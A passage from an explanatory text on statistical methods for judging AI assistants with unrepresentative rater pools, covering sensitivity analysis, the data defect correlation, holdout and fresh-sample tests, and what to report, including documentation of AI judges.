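bias = ρ × √( Var(Y) × Var(w) × R² / (1 − R²) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the error in the weights and the raters' verdicts, Y. R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the error. The developer can calculate Var(Y) and Var(w) but has to try different values of ρ and R².

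In the health pool, Var(Y) is 0.24 and Var(w) is 1 for the age weights. R² is 0.71 when the weights leave out confidence with computers, because the ideal weight for an older rater is either 1 or 9, depending on that confidence, while the age weights give every older rater 3. The bias is 6 points even though the correlation ρ is only 0.08. A missing trait that is weakly related to the verdicts can therefore cause a large bias if the pool is badly unbalanced on it.

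The *robustness value* summarises the analysis in one number. It is the share of the variation in both the ideal weights and the verdicts that the error would have to explain to reverse the result:

robustness value = ½ × (√(k² + 4k) − k), where k = (estimate − threshold)² / (Var(Y) × Var(w))

Hartman and Huang reweighted two state polls from 2020. After reweighting, Biden led by 4.6 points in Michigan, with a robustness value of 0.11, and trailed by 0.4 points in North Carolina, with a value of 0.01. Both polls had the right winner, so a result can be correct even when a low value shows that it is fragile. With a threshold of 50%, the health estimate has a value of 0 when weighted by age and about 0.06 when weighted by age and confidence.

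Such numbers are hard to interpret alone, so Hartman and Huang compare them with the effect of removing a known trait from the weights. Removing age raises the health estimate from 50% to 60%, so a missing trait as influential as age could shift it by about 10 points. The comparison may understate the possible error if the strongest influence on verdicts is a trait nobody recorded.

### What a very large pool is worth

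Products often collect ratings from anyone who cares to leave one, and the number can run into the millions. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why such a pool can be less informative than a small random sample. For any pool,

pool average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where f is the share of the population in the pool and σ is the standard deviation of verdicts in the population. In this formula, ρ is the *data defect correlation*, the correlation across the whole population between taking part and preferring A. The equation is exact and needs no assumptions about how people came to take part, provided they report their views accurately.

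Suppose the health assistant has a million users and 100,000 of them volunteer a verdict. People who prefer A are slightly more likely to respond, at 11.7% compared with 8.7% of those who prefer B. The correlation between preferring A and responding is only 0.05, but √(0.9 / 0.1) is 3 and σ is 0.496, so the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.496, or 7.4 points. Among the volunteers, 51.4% prefer A, with a conventional 95% interval of about 0.3 points on either side, but only 44% of all users do.

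Setting this error equal to that of a random sample gives the number of random users the pool is worth, which is at most about

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Answers from the 100,000 volunteers are as accurate as answers from 44 people chosen at random. This number depends on the fraction of the population that takes part, so it would also be 44 for 1 million volunteers from 10 million users if the correlation were the same. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 election survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, or 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as answers from about 400 chosen at random.

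Matching people on demographics doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a 2024 survey of 60,000 people matched to the US adult population. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each predicted Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as 12 to 22 random voters would. Those samples included people who didn't go on to vote, which may account for part of the error. But when Chooi counted only confirmed voters, Trump's share was still off by about 12 points in a typical state.

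*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual effective sample size leaves out any remaining bias. The age-weighted health pool of 200 raters has an effective sample size of 100, but with its 6-point bias included, it is only as accurate as a random sample of about 41 users. Without weighting, the bias is 16 points, and the pool would be less accurate than a random sample of 10 users even if it grew to 100,000 raters.

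A developer can't calculate the data defect correlation from the pool alone, because everyone in it took part, but an earlier comparison with the truth can help estimate it. Chooi applied the average correlation from 2016 to the 2024 survey, which reduced the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This worked because similar people were missing in both years. A developer could compare volunteers with a random sample for one version of an assistant and use the result to correct the volunteers' judgments of the next version, but would need to repeat the comparison occasionally.

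*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of two large vaccination surveys, objects that the correlation is hard to interpret when people misreport their answers and doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. The second objection matters for product ratings. If volunteers always overstate satisfaction by 7 points, their ratings measure its level poorly but can still show that it fell last week.

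### Testing the prediction

Bounds and sensitivity analyses show only how a prediction could go wrong, so it should also be tested for actual errors. Tests that need no new data are a sensible place to start.

**The developer can test the prediction by hiding one group.** The developer removes the group's verdicts, predicts them from the other raters, and compares the prediction with the actual verdicts. In the pool of 1,000, the 50 older raters who aren't confident with computers are a good test, because a model without an interaction between age and confidence would overstate their preference for A by 20 points. An error like this suggests a problem with the model. If adding interactions doesn't reduce the error, the developer should return to the overlap audit and recruit more of the group instead of extrapolating to it.

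Kim, who hid segments of a Korean media survey in this way, recommends repeating the test with several sample sizes, because a method that only returns its starting guess can seem accurate at a single size. The worst error matters as well as the average. With small samples, the method that started from AI personas' figures did worst on average, but its largest error on any segment was 42 points, compared with 50 for multilevel regression and post-stratification. Hiding a whole age band, rather than one sex within it, would be a harder test.

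If the raters came from two websites, the developer can hide one site's verdicts and predict them from the other's, after weighting for the recorded traits. Suppose 40% of older raters on one site prefer A, but only 32% of those on the other do. Age then doesn't capture everything that affects their preferences, and the 8-point gap is a realistic value to try for d in the sensitivity analysis. The gap suggests a difference in recruitment, or in instructions if the sites used different ones. Giving both sites the same instructions would show which is responsible. A successful prediction is weaker evidence than a failed one, because paid raters on both sites may differ from users in the same way.

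**Compare with a fresh sample of the target.** This is the only one of these tests that can reveal a difference between users and every kind of rater. The developer must not have used the sample to build or correct the estimate. It also has to be fairly large. Even if the weighted estimate of 50% had no sampling noise of its own, the developer would need about 540 random users for an 80% chance of detecting that the true figure is 44%. The pattern of errors helps to identify the cause:

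| Result in the fresh sample | Step to revisit |
|---|---|
| Each group's figure is right, but the total is wrong | Population shares or weights |
| One group's figure is wrong | Recorded traits, or recruitment within that group |
| All groups are off by a similar amount | Instructions, rating screen or AI judge |
| Only some topics are wrong | Choice of prompts |
| The error shrinks when excluded raters are restored | Quality filter |

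A method can have a small average error and still be overconfident, so the developer should also check how many of its 95% intervals contain the true value across many questions. The developer has only the fresh sample's estimate of that value, which has its own error. If a prediction's standard error is 2 points and the fresh sample's is 5, a perfectly calibrated interval will contain the sample's figure only about 53% of the time. The developer should instead check whether the prediction and the sample's figure differ by less than 1.96 × √(2² + 5²), or 10.6 points, which should happen 95% of the time.

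If coverage is low and the errors are mostly in one direction, the estimate is biased, and the table above can help find the cause. If the errors are in both directions, the interval probably leaves out some of the uncertainty, such as uncertainty in the weights or the model. Coverage can also be good overall but poor in some segments. When Kim looked at segments where almost everyone or almost no one gave a particular answer, intervals from multilevel regression and post-stratification contained the true figure only 68% of the time.

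### What to report

To judge a prediction, a reader needs enough information to repeat these checks. The table uses the age-weighted health pool of 200 as an example.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target | Current users, counting each person once, with 60% aged 55 or over, and the source of that figure |
| Pool | 200 raters, 20% aged 55 or over, and the dates on which they rated |
| Recruitment | Where raters came from, their pay, and how many were invited, started and finished |
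| Instructions | The full wording, and whether raters could declare a tie |
| Exclusions | Each filter, how many people it removed from each group, and the estimate without it |
| Overlap | Each group's share of the target and number of raters, with a similar table for topics |
| Weights | 3 for older raters and 0.5 for younger ones, and any trimming |
| Effective sample size | 100, with a note that this ignores bias |
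| Agreement by group | Two older raters agree 52% of the time, two younger ones 54.5%, and one of each 47% |
| Estimate and bounds | 50%, plus or minus 10 points for sampling noise, and 41% to 53% depending on how many older users are confident with computers |

AI judges need further documentation. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for developers, grouped on five cards that cover the context, the criteria, the judge's set-up, its evaluation and the earlier trials. Developers would state the model's version and settings, the date they used it, the full prompt and how they calculated the final score. These details matter because a company can change or withdraw its model without notice, which makes the result impossible to reproduce. Developers would also report which other models and prompts they tried, whether the results are broken down, and when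 the judge will need another evaluation.

Two of the questions concern the intended audience and whose values the criteria reflect, but none covers the makeup of the target population or how the people whose verdicts validated the judge compare with it. A developer who uses the cards to report a prediction about users should add both, along with the text of any personas. Chehbouni and colleagues based the questions on earlier research and didn't test whether filling in the cards improves evaluations.
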